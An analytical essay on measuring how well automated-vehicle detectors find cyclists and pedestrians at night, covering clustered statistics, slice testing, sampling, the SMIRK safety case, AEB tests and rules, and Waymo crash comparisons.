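In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a KITTI example in which a lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames in a row. They attribute this to the distance and to black surfaces absorbing the laser light. If the detector missed the car in 5% of frames independently, the probability of missing it in all three would be 1 in 8,000. A tracker that assumed independence would calculate an 11% probability that the car was still there. Allowing for persistent misses raised that probability to 88%.

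Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results for the same cyclist are no more alike than results for different cyclists, and 1 if the detector finds each cyclist either in every frame or in none. With m frames per cyclist, the design effect and the effective sample size are:

- Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ
- Effective sample size = number of boxes / design effect

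Suppose 1,000 boxes come from 50 cyclists, each seen in 20 frames, with a correlation of 0.8 between detection results for the same cyclist. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, so the boxes carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. If the detector finds half of the boxes, the 95% interval is 38% to 62%. Treating all 1,000 as independent would give 47% to 53%.

Motro and Ghosh tested on ten KITTI scenes with 8,307 labelled boxes but only 281 vehicles, or about 30 boxes per vehicle. At the same assumed correlation of 0.8, the 8,307 boxes would give only about as much information as 350 independent ones. Simons's small test set of cyclists has the same problem.

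Even a weak correlation reduces the effective sample size substantially when there are many frames per person. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to groups of similar prompts for language models. With a correlation of 0.1 and groups of 25, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal one. The paper also cautions that using an effective sample size in an ordinary interval formula is an approximation.

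Engineers can avoid having to assume a correlation by calculating a clustered standard error from the results themselves. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for language-model tests with several questions about the same text, and the method carries over to several frames of the same cyclist:

1. Score each box 1 if the detector found it and 0 if not, and subtract the overall recall.
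2. Add up these differences for each cyclist, and square each cyclist's total.
3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of boxes.

If the detector finds 25 of the 50 cyclists in all 20 frames and never finds the other 25, each cyclist's deviations from the 50% recall add up to +10 or −10. The squares of these totals sum to 5,000, so the standard error is √5,000/1,000, or 7.1 percentage points. The ordinary formula for 1,000 independent boxes gives 1.6.

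Another solution is to score each cyclist once, for example by whether the detector found the cyclist without long gaps from the point where the car would have to start braking. This also fits the risk better than a count of frames. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that collisions depended much more on the length of the gaps in detection than on the share of frames with a detection. Above a share of about 75%, further increases made no difference.

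Even if each cyclist is scored only once, the results are not fully independent. Fifty cyclists filmed on one rainy evening share the same weather, streets and camera settings, so a test set needs many separate drives as well as many riders.

### False alarms from testing many slices

Engineers usually check whether a slice is weak by calculating a p-value, the chance of seeing a performance gap at least as large as the one observed if the detector did no worse on the slice than elsewhere. With a limit of 0.05, about one in 20 tests on sound slices raises a false alarm. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) notes that eight such tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, since 1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34. With the 108 combinations of class, light, weather and distance in the earlier example, about five sound slices would look weak, and the chance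 of at least one false alarm is 99.6% if the tests are independent.

*Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) explains two common ways to limit these errors. One controls the chance of making any false discovery, and the other controls the expected share of discoveries that are false.

The Bonferroni correction reduces the chance of any false alarm by dividing the significance limit by the number of tests. Suppose an engineer tests ten slices, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03. At an uncorrected limit of 0.05, all five slices count as weak. Bonferroni lowers the limit to 0.05/10 = 0.005, so only the first two do.

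The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false positives among the slices it accepts. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on, and accepts every slice up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. In this example it accepts four slices, because the fourth p-value, 0.018, is below 0.020 but the fifth, 0.03, is above 0.025.

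Both methods work best when the engineer knows the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder, a search program by Chung and colleagues, uses alpha-investing, which doesn't require that number. Each test draws on an error budget of, say, 0.05, and each weak slice found adds to the budget. Slice Finder uses the whole budget on each test instead of saving some for later tests, on the assumption that many of the real weak slices turn up early.

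Slice Finder also requires the gap to be large, because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a big slice. It divides the gap in average error between the slice and the rest of the data by a typical standard deviation, and counts a result of 0.8 or more as large. Night cyclists in the invented test set would score 1.1. Their p-value would also pass a Bonferroni correction for 108 tests, so a slice of only 40 can pass a strict test if the gap is large enough.

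However, Slice Finder might never test that slice. It starts with slices defined by one property and does not subdivide those it finds to be weak. If it finds that "night" is weak, it reports that slice and skips "cyclists at night".

Strict corrections make real weaknesses easier to miss, which is a serious drawback when the weakness concerns people a car might hit. Engineers can reduce this risk by treating planned and discovered slices differently. They should report the recall and its interval for a few dangerous slices named before the test, whatever the p-values are. For slices found by searching, they should apply a correction and then repeat the test on images not used in the search.

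### Sampling night cyclists on purpose

If night cyclists make up 0.4% of labelled road users, collecting 250 of them by random sampling takes about 62,500 labels. Stratified sampling fills a rare slice with fewer labels. Engineers divide the unlabelled recordings into groups, called strata, using information such as the time of day, then draw a chosen number at random from each.

Consider a pool of 5,000 cyclists, 4,800 by day and 200 at night, and a budget for labelling 400. Suppose the detector's recall is 85% by day and 50% at night.

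| Division of the 400 labels | Day | Night | 95% interval for night recall | Standard error of overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the pool | 384 | 16 | 28% to 72% | 1.8 points |
| Neyman allocation | 378 | 22 | 31% to 69% | 1.8 points |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 43% to 57% | 2.4 points |

Labeling equal numbers from each stratum makes the overall estimate somewhat less precise but shrinks the night interval to less than a third of its width. Neyman allocation makes the overall estimate as precise as possible by giving more labels to strata that are larger or have more variable results. It adds only six night cyclists here because they contribute little to the average.

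Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, recommend proportional allocation for estimating a model's overall accuracy. On some image-classification datasets, it was ten times as efficient as simple random sampling. But a team that uses it will still have too few night cyclists to judge them separately. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that Neyman allocation can do worse than random sampling when the estimates of variability are wrong, as they might be for a daytime detector on night images.

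Oversampling distorts the plain average. In a sample of 200 daytime and 200 night cyclists, the detector finds 170 by day and 100 at night, or 67.5% overall. But each daytime cyclist in the sample represents 24 in the pool, while each night cyclist represents only one. The correct estimate for the pool is (170 × 24 + 100 × 1)/5,000 = 83.6%.

This correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each result by that item's probability of selection. It works only if every item had some chance of selection. Under RISC's ranking, the other 800 frames had no chance, so no reweighting can turn the 87.3% miss rate in the top 200 into an estimate for all 1,000. For future work, Hüger suggests adding quotas for each slice and a random control group. If the engineers draw at random within each quota and record the probabilities, they can use the same labels for both the stress test and an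 overall estimate.

The Zenseact data would allow such a design for night cyclists. Alibeigi and colleagues provide the sun's elevation for each frame and a count of "vulnerable vehicles", a class that includes bicycles, motorcycles and wheelchairs. An engineer could select frames with the sun well below the horizon and at least one vulnerable vehicle, then use the labels to pick out people riding bicycles. The main part of the dataset contains separate scenes instead of continuous video, so the same rider should rarely appear more than once.

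The engineer should draw cyclists from those frames at random and not pick the ones that look hardest, or the night result will be biased too. Drawing equal numbers of daytime cyclists, night pedestrians and daytime pedestrians would help separate the effect of darkness from that of the bicycle. With 250 people in each of the four groups, the test would have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap between day and night cyclists. If the recordings contain only 40 night cyclists, the team has to record more.

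## Pass marks for night and for cyclists: a safety case, track tests and vehicle rules

A team needs to decide what recall is good enough, as well as how many night cyclists to test. Developers set minimums in their safety cases, consumer organisations set them in track-test ratings, and regulators set them in law. Of the minimums described here, some cover pedestrians at night and others cover cyclists by day, but none covers cyclists at night.

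### The requirements in SMIRK's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built to run in a simulator.

SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and calculates the time to collision (TTC), assuming the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. When the TTC falls below 4 seconds, a YOLOv5s camera detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects detections that do not resemble the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. The cage mainly uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct images of pedestrians, which reconstructs unfamiliar objects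 badly. If the cage accepts the detection, SMIRK brakes at full force.

The table gives the requirements and the results on the verification data, a set of simulated images that the developers did not use for training.

| Requirement | Limit | Result with safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 3.2% |
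| False detections per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with no more than one miss | At least 99% | 97.7% |
| Error in position within 80 metres | At most 50 cm | At most 12.8 cm |
| Images processed per second | At least 10 | About 19 for the slowest image |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but it fails the requirement on five-frame sequences as written. That requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The test used a limit of 3%, and SMIRK's figure was 2.3%. Without the safety cage, the figure was 0.13%, which is within both limits.

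The first two results are also unusual in dividing by all images, including those with no pedestrian. Dividing by the number of pedestrians instead gives a recall of 98.0% within 80 metres and a miss rate of 3.4% within 50 metres, so SMIRK still passes both.

The 93% limit comes from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York process for building safety cases for machine learning. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could achieve it, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. The 80-metre range has a clearer basis, because at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in 4 seconds.

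The limits are much stricter for false detections than for misses because Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could do nothing about sudden braking for no reason. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but judged that the driver could still brake in that case. They set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 to meet the false-detection limit. Their reasoning about misses depends on an attentive driver, so an ADS developer could not reuse the 7% limit on the same grounds. Attention can lapse even when watching the road is someone's job, as it did in Tempe, where the operator was looking at a phone.

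### SMIRK's results by slice

Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on the whole verification set and on eight slices. The recall figures below come from their counts of detected and missed pedestrians.

| Slice | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Within 50 metres | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 to 80 metres away | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
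| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Male | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Female | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The weakest slice is people entering or leaving the camera's view. Borg and colleagues call them "occluded", although nothing stands in front of them. With the safety cage on, SMIRK missed 226 of 1,031, or 22%. The detector alone missed 165, which is also its total number of misses within 50 metres, so the two counts probably cover the same images.

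The 7% limit applies to everyone within 50 metres, and people at the edge of the image are only about 1% of that group, so misses among them barely affect the result. But another requirement is that the component must perform as required in all situations within the ODD. On a strict reading, the 22% miss rate at the edge of the image violates that requirement. Borg and colleagues record the weakness in a log of known errors and describe it as expected.

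SMIRK found 99.4% of children within 80 metres, the range that the requirements cover. Children look like the next weakest group when those farther away are included, because nearly all the missed ones were beyond that range. Borg and colleagues applied the numerical limits to children separately, which they did not do for people at the edge of the image.

The gap between men and women appeared only when the safety cage was on. The cage wrongly rejected 2,762 pedestrians whom the detector had found, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were male. However, the verification set contains only three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The "male" slice is therefore a single simulated man in work clothes. The training data had two men, one in casual clothes and one in a business suit, so the cage probably rejected the construction worker because he looked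 unlike either of them. Once the cage has rejected someone, it keeps rejecting them, which may explain why so many five-frame sequences failed.

Within 80 metres, the cage removed 307 false detections but caused those 2,762 misses. Overall recall dropped by 1.4 points, but recall for pedestrians within 50 metres dropped by 3.2 points and recall for the construction worker by 3.8.

The statistical error looks tiny with 208,884 images, but three human figures are little evidence of how SMIRK would handle a fourth. The independent engineers could detect the problem with the construction worker only because the developers had kept him out of the training data.

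Borg and colleagues also ran 25 complete braking scenarios. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 m/s. Even immediate detection left too little time to brake, and the car hardly slowed before impact.

### Leaving darkness and cyclists out of the ODD

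SMIRK's ODD is a rural road in clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and the headlights off. There is at most one pedestrian, who must be upright, and no other traffic, which rules out bicycles. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions to keep the first safety case manageable. They also say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

SMIRK's developers chose the mix of simulated pedestrians partly to resemble the people killed on Swedish roads. Adult men make up 57% of those deaths and 50% of SMIRK's data. The safety case does not apply the same reasoning to lighting, even though the US death figures suggest lighting matters at least as much.

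Excluding darkness is sound if the vehicle actually stops operating in the dark, because that removes the hazard. A daytime campus shuttle, for example, can return to its depot before sunset, and the operator can enforce this with a clock.

A braking system in a private car is different, because people still drive the car after sunset. If the system switches off or becomes unreliable in the dark, the driver loses protection when it is most useful. Excluding darkness may still be honest, and the driver is still responsible for braking, but people could come to rely on a system that worked all summer. The developer should at least show that the system detects darkness and alerts the driver.

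SMIRK's developers came close to building such a check. They first gave the safety cage the whole camera image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But this version could not tell pedestrians from cones and other simple shapes, so they gave it only the pixels around each detected object instead. A separate check on the whole image, or a light sensor, could have detected the change in conditions.

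Cyclists are harder to exclude than darkness, because a car can detect that the sun has set but cannot keep cyclists off a public road. Excluding them works on a closed site or a motorway where bicycles are banned. Elsewhere, another system has to avoid the cyclists, and someone has to show that it exists and works. SMIRK's design assumes that the car has other forms of collision avoidance, but the safety case does not test them.

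The wording of SMIRK's main requirement makes this gap worse, because SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Read literally, the requirement forbids braking for a cyclist, so a version that hit a cyclist without braking would comply.

### Track tests of automatic emergency braking

Track tests measure whether a production car avoids a dummy, so they combine detection, prediction and braking in one result. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four sedans with pedestrian AEB. At 20 mph in daylight, they avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs. When a child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, they hit it in 89% of runs. In the dark, none of the systems was effective, even for the crossing adult.

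Those were 2019 models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, introduced a night rating in 2022. It tests cars on an unlit track with low beams and with high beams. An adult dummy crosses the road as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph, or stands near the edge of the lane as it approaches at 25 or 37 mph. Cars earn points for how much they slow down. Of the first 23 models tested, 19 had earned one of the top two grades by day. At night only 11 did, and four received no credit.

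The AAA and IIHS results suggest that systems improved in the dark between 2019 and 2022, but the two organisations tested different cars in different ways. IIHS's comparison of the same 23 models by day and at night is better evidence that a good daytime grade does not guarantee a good one in the dark. Manufacturers had also known about the daytime test for longer and could develop their systems to pass it.

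In a 2025 IIHS experiment, reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing made the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 less likely to brake for a dummy crossing the road. Researchers drove these two cars and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, towards the dummy at 25 mph and varied its clothing and the street lighting. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one.

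Bright strips on a dark background may break up the outline that the detector learned to recognise, so people wearing reflective strips may be harder for it to detect, even though the strips make them much easier for a human driver to see. The experiment tested only three car models and did not establish the cause. The Forester's results show that the clothing does not cause every system to fail. Together with SMIRK's construction worker, they are a good reason to evaluate people in work clothes as a separate slice.

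In 2022, AAA also ran a crossing test with a cyclist dummy, in daylight only. Three cars with driver assistance switched on hit the dummy in 5 of 15 runs.

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme that awards cars up to five stars, runs more thorough cyclist tests. Under its 2023 protocol, a car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h while a cyclist dummy crosses at 15 km/h from the near side or 20 km/h from the far side. In one version, parked cars hide the cyclist until shortly before the crossing. Other tests place the cyclist ahead of the car in the same lane or across its path as it turns. The protocol repeats several pedestrian tests in the dark but runs the cyclist tests only in daylight. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocols vary the test conditions more widely.

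Under the 2023 marking scheme, a car can sometimes earn the points for a run even if it hits the cyclist dummy. In crossing tests above 40 km/h, it only has to slow by at least 20 km/h, so a car that approaches at 60 km/h and hits the dummy at 40 km/h passes. This is reasonable for a rating, because a slower impact is less dangerous, but a high score does not necessarily mean a high rate of avoided collisions.

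Euro NCAP's headline percentage for vulnerable road users combines even more, including how well the bonnet and windscreen cushion a pedestrian's head and how well the car brakes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A soft bonnet can therefore offset weak braking in the dark. Buyers and engineers should check the detailed report, which gives results by scenario.

### Vehicle rules in the United States and Europe

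Ratings put pressure on manufacturers, but only a legal standard can keep a car off the market. In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires AEB on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a legal commentary, summarises its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

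The pedestrian tests allow no contact with the dummy. In the night tests, ambient light must be no more than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and the car has to pass with low beams as well as high beams. The highest test speed is about 37 mph for a crossing pedestrian and 40 mph for one walking along the road. The SUV in Tempe was travelling at about 44 mph. The rule would require a pedestrian system to operate at 44 mph, but no test would check that it could avoid a crossing pedestrian at that speed.

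FMVSS 127 does not cover cyclists, so a car that never brakes for a bicycle could still meet the standard. NHTSA considered including cyclists but left them out of the 2024 rule while it continued research on how to test for them.

Manufacturers originally had until 1 September 2029 to comply, or 2030 for small-volume producers. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024) made minor amendments, including a correction to the test with a partly hidden pedestrian. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main industry group, asked a federal court to review the rule. The court has put the case on hold.

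On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to September 2031 and September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces the delay as if it were final, and some trade publications reported it that way, though FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* notes further down that it is a notice of proposed rulemaking.

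Braking performance in the dark is one reason for the delay. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models in which AEB performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line, quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

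The industry's main public objection concerns speed, not darkness. In Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the Alliance argues that avoiding a vehicle ahead at 62 mph is unrealistic and warns that AEB tuned to meet the rule would brake erratically. SMIRK's developers faced the same trade-off between misses and false braking, and a manufacturer could meet a strict rule by making its system brake too readily. The test results suggest that darkness is a real difficulty too, but they also show why a minimum is needed.

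Nearly every new car has some form of AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The promise did not require the systems to work for pedestrians at night. The government's consumer ratings were due to add pedestrian AEB with 2026 models, but NHTSA (2025) postponed this by a year.

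EU law, by contrast, has required AEB for cyclists as well as pedestrians on all new cars since July 2026. United Nations Regulation No. 152 governs AEB on cars and vans in the EU and many other countries, and its second series of amendments added bicycles. In the test, a bicycle crosses at 15 km/h in front of a car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h. The car must avoid hitting it at speeds up to roughly 40 km/h and slow down substantially at higher speeds.

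The pass mark is lower for bicycles, with up to 20% of runs allowed to fail, compared with 10% for pedestrians. More importantly for night riding, the required performance applies only in daylight of at least 2,000 lux. The regulation states that a car might not achieve the same results in other conditions. It forbids manufacturers to switch the system off in those conditions, but sets no minimum performance that an inspector could check.

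The next table shows which road users and lighting each test or rule covers.

| Test or rule | Pedestrians by day | Pedestrians in the dark | Cyclists by day | Cyclists in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK safety case | Yes | No | No | No |
| IIHS ratings, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Euro NCAP, 2023 protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FMVSS 127 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UN Regulation 152, second series | Yes | In part | Yes | In part |

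"In part" means the system must stay on but does not have to reach a set performance. Passing both the pedestrian test in the dark and the cyclist test by day is some evidence about cyclists in the dark, but as the invented test set showed, it does not determine how well the system detects them. A dummy on a bicycle and a dark track are both already standard equipment, so combining them would be a modest extension.

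### What the ISO standards require

The track tests and rules apply to AEB, which takes over for a second or two. Developers of an ADS, which drives the whole time, also rely on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot pick out a cyclist in the dark. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions.

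ISO 21448 was still a draft when Borg and colleagues used it, and ISO published it in 2022. Under the standard, the developer first specifies the system and analyses what could go wrong. For each unacceptable risk, the developer identifies triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that lead to hazardous behaviour, and changes the system if necessary. Testers then verify the system against the known hazardous scenarios, and validate it by searching for unknown ones and estimating how likely the car is to meet them. Any new hazardous scenario they find is added to the known ones, and the process repeats.

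Under this process, a developer whose ODD includes night streets with cyclists should identify "cyclist in the dark" as a known risk and test it. But ISO 21448 does not set a minimum recall for detecting cyclists in the dark. The developer chooses the criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for systems that use artificial intelligence. Under this guidance, developers should derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify what the training and test data must contain, and show that the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate. The document sets no recall figure or minimum number of images for any slice either.

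SMIRK's data requirements, for example, call for the full range of environmental factors within the ODD, every type of pedestrian expected there, pedestrian speeds from standing still to 15 km/h, and distances from 10 to 100 metres. A reviewer can check the data against each requirement. But they all refer to the ODD, so a developer who leaves darkness out of the ODD does not have to collect any night images.

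An international standard has good reasons not to set a numerical pass mark. A 7% miss rate per frame may be harmless if the misses are scattered and the tracker fills the gaps, but fatal if they all affect one person. The right limit also depends on speed, other sensors and whether a driver can take over. But developers still need a number, and a figure from a worked example can become the norm, as the 93% did for SMIRK. A standard could reduce this risk without choosing the number by requiring developers to publish a limit for each dangerous slice, the reasoning behind it and the result.

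### Weighting a miss by its danger

A single recall limit is hard to justify partly because recall counts every miss equally. Suppose two detectors each find 90 of 100 cyclists. The first misses ten who are 100 metres away, and the second misses ten who are 20 metres ahead in the car's lane. A car that needs 41 metres to stop, like the Uber SUV, could still detect the ten distant cyclists and stop in time, but it could not stop in time for the ten nearby.

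The simplest remedy is to calculate recall only for people within the stopping distance plus a margin, as SMIRK does with its 50- and 80-metre limits. Such a limit is easy to check, but it treats a cyclist in the car's lane the same as one riding away on a side street.

Time to collision (TTC) takes movement into account. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 30 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 m/s in the same lane, it gains 10 metres every second and the TTC is 3 seconds. If the cyclist rides towards the car at 5 m/s instead, the TTC is 1.5 seconds. An engineer can report recall for each band of TTC or give misses with a shorter TTC more weight.

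Time to collision (TTC) assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are, which is often wrong for the people who matter most. A child waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until they step out, so a score based only on TTC would not count a detector's failure to spot them before then. A score based on distance is cruder, but it would count that miss. Reporting both covers more cases than either alone.

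The choice of measure can change which detector looks best. Jiang and colleagues tested two detectors on a red sedan on a rainy night. DyHead had the higher average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, 36% against 29% for GLIP, but GLIP detected the car reliably out to an average of 37 metres, compared with 22 for DyHead. Each distance is an average over many definitions of "reliable", so an engineer should fix one definition before using such a distance in a braking calculation.

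Averages over road users hide differences in detection distance, just as they do in recall. Mask2Former, one of the networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, reliably outlined the sedan out to an average of 107 metres in clear daylight, but the dummy pedestrian only out to 24 metres. A minimum detection distance should therefore apply separately to each kind of road user and lighting.

Planner-based scores go further and measure how much a perception error changes what the car would do. Philion, Kar and Fidler introduced the best-known one, planning KL-divergence (PKL), in 2020. It uses a planner, a network that predicts where the car should be over the next few seconds. The planner runs once with the human labels and once with the detector's output. PKL compares the two predictions:

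PKL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

Here x is a possible future position of the car, p(x) is its probability given the labels, and q(x) is its probability given the detections. The sum covers all positions and future time steps. If the detector's errors do not affect the plan, PKL is zero.

In a simplified example, the planner can only slow down or continue. When the labels include a cyclist ahead, it gives slowing down a probability of 90%. If the detector misses the cyclist, that probability falls to 10%. PKL is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a cyclist on the far pavement, and the probability of slowing down falls only from 5% to 4%, PKL is about 0.001. Each case counts as one miss in recall, but PKL is more than a thousand times as high in the first.

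The main objection to PKL is that it depends on the planner. A planner that ignores cyclists produces the same plan whether or not the detector finds them, so PKL is zero for every missed cyclist. In Tempe, Uber's software did not place Elaine Herzberg in the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. If the detector had missed her completely until then, the plan would hardly have changed, and PKL based on that planner would have been close to zero, the score for a harmless miss.

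Defenders of planner-based scores can reply that this dependence on the planner is partly intended, since a detection error causes harm only through what the car does. A developer who wants to know how a particular car will behave should use that car's planner. To compare detectors, researchers can give them all the same planner, as Philion and colleagues did with one trained on recordings of human driving. They can also repeat the comparison with several planners to see whether the ranking stays the same.

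The reply works for comparing detectors but is weaker for setting a safety minimum. Using the same planner for every detector makes the comparison consistent, but that planner may still be wrong about cyclists, and several planners trained on the same recordings may share the same flaw. PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not whether the change is dangerous, so needless braking for a shadow can score as badly as a missed person. A developer who updates the planner also has to recalculate every score.

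A minimum recall within stopping distance avoids these problems because it requires the detector to find the cyclist whatever the planner would do next. PKL can then help engineers decide which of the remaining misses to fix first, but it needs to be broken down by subgroup as much as recall does.

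## Crash records by lighting and road user

Crash records are a weak check on the detection gaps found in datasets. A car whose detector often misses cyclists should eventually hit more of them, but crash counts reveal little about how well the detector works, and none of the records described here gives a crash rate for cyclists in the dark. The most complete records come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. They suggest that its cars injure far fewer cyclists and pedestrians per mile than human drivers do.

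### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected (86% fewer), and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected (93% fewer). These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

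Waymo marks both reductions as statistically significant, but its table by crash type has no intervals. We can estimate them with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, if we treat the human figure as exact. The 95% interval is 74% to 94% fewer crashes for cyclists and 84% to 97% fewer for pedestrians.

Those intervals do not account for error in the human benchmark. Waymo starts from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then raises the injury figures because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. If the underreporting adjustment divides reported crashes by 0.68, removing it would lower the expected number of cyclist crashes from 65 to about 44, and Waymo's 9 would still be 80% fewer.

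### A second comparison with a different answer for cyclists

Researchers at IIHS made their own comparison. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and until June 2025 it covered even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers, by contrast, don't report around half of their crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

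To make the two sets of crashes comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded incidents that happened on private property, had a person driving or were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. By this count, Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).

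The results for cyclists and pedestrians are much less certain:

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any injury | Serious enough to report to police |
| Cyclist crashes, against human benchmark | 9 against 65 | 3 against 2.5 |
| Difference for cyclists | 86% fewer | 19% more |
| 95% interval | 74% to 94% fewer | 62% fewer to 269% more |
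| Pedestrian crashes, against human benchmark | 7 against 93 | 1 against 4.2 |
| Difference for pedestrians | 93% fewer | 76% fewer |
| 95% interval | 84% to 97% fewer | 97% fewer to 69% more |

The IIHS study includes only three cyclist crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than human drivers around cyclists. But the two intervals for cyclists do not overlap, so small numbers do not explain the whole disagreement.

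Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark of 65 expected crashes amounts to 0.24 per million miles, almost five times the 0.05 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for human drivers. Waymo's own cyclist crash rates differ much less between the two studies, at 0.03 and 0.06 per million miles.

Adjusting for unreported crashes raises Waymo's benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. Location probably explains much of the remaining difference from Teoh and colleagues' figure. They used whole urban areas, so their figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's taxis spend more time in dense districts, where a driver is likely to meet more cyclists per mile.

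That makes Waymo's benchmark more suitable, but its cyclist result depends heavily on the company's own adjustments. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 14 cyclist crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo's 9 is not clearly fewer. The evidence favours the conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer cyclists than average drivers would on the same streets, but its support for the 86% figure is weaker.

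### Crashes in the dark without miles in the dark

Teoh and colleagues also sorted the crashes by lighting. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn against concluding that Waymo's cars have more trouble at night, because they had no figures for the miles that either group drove in the dark.

Because the actual share of night driving is missing, the next table gives Waymo's crash rate in the dark, relative to its rate in the light, for three assumed shares.

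| Share of Waymo's miles in the dark | Crash rate in the dark relative to the light |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 times as high |
| 41% | The same |
| 50% | 0.7 times as high |

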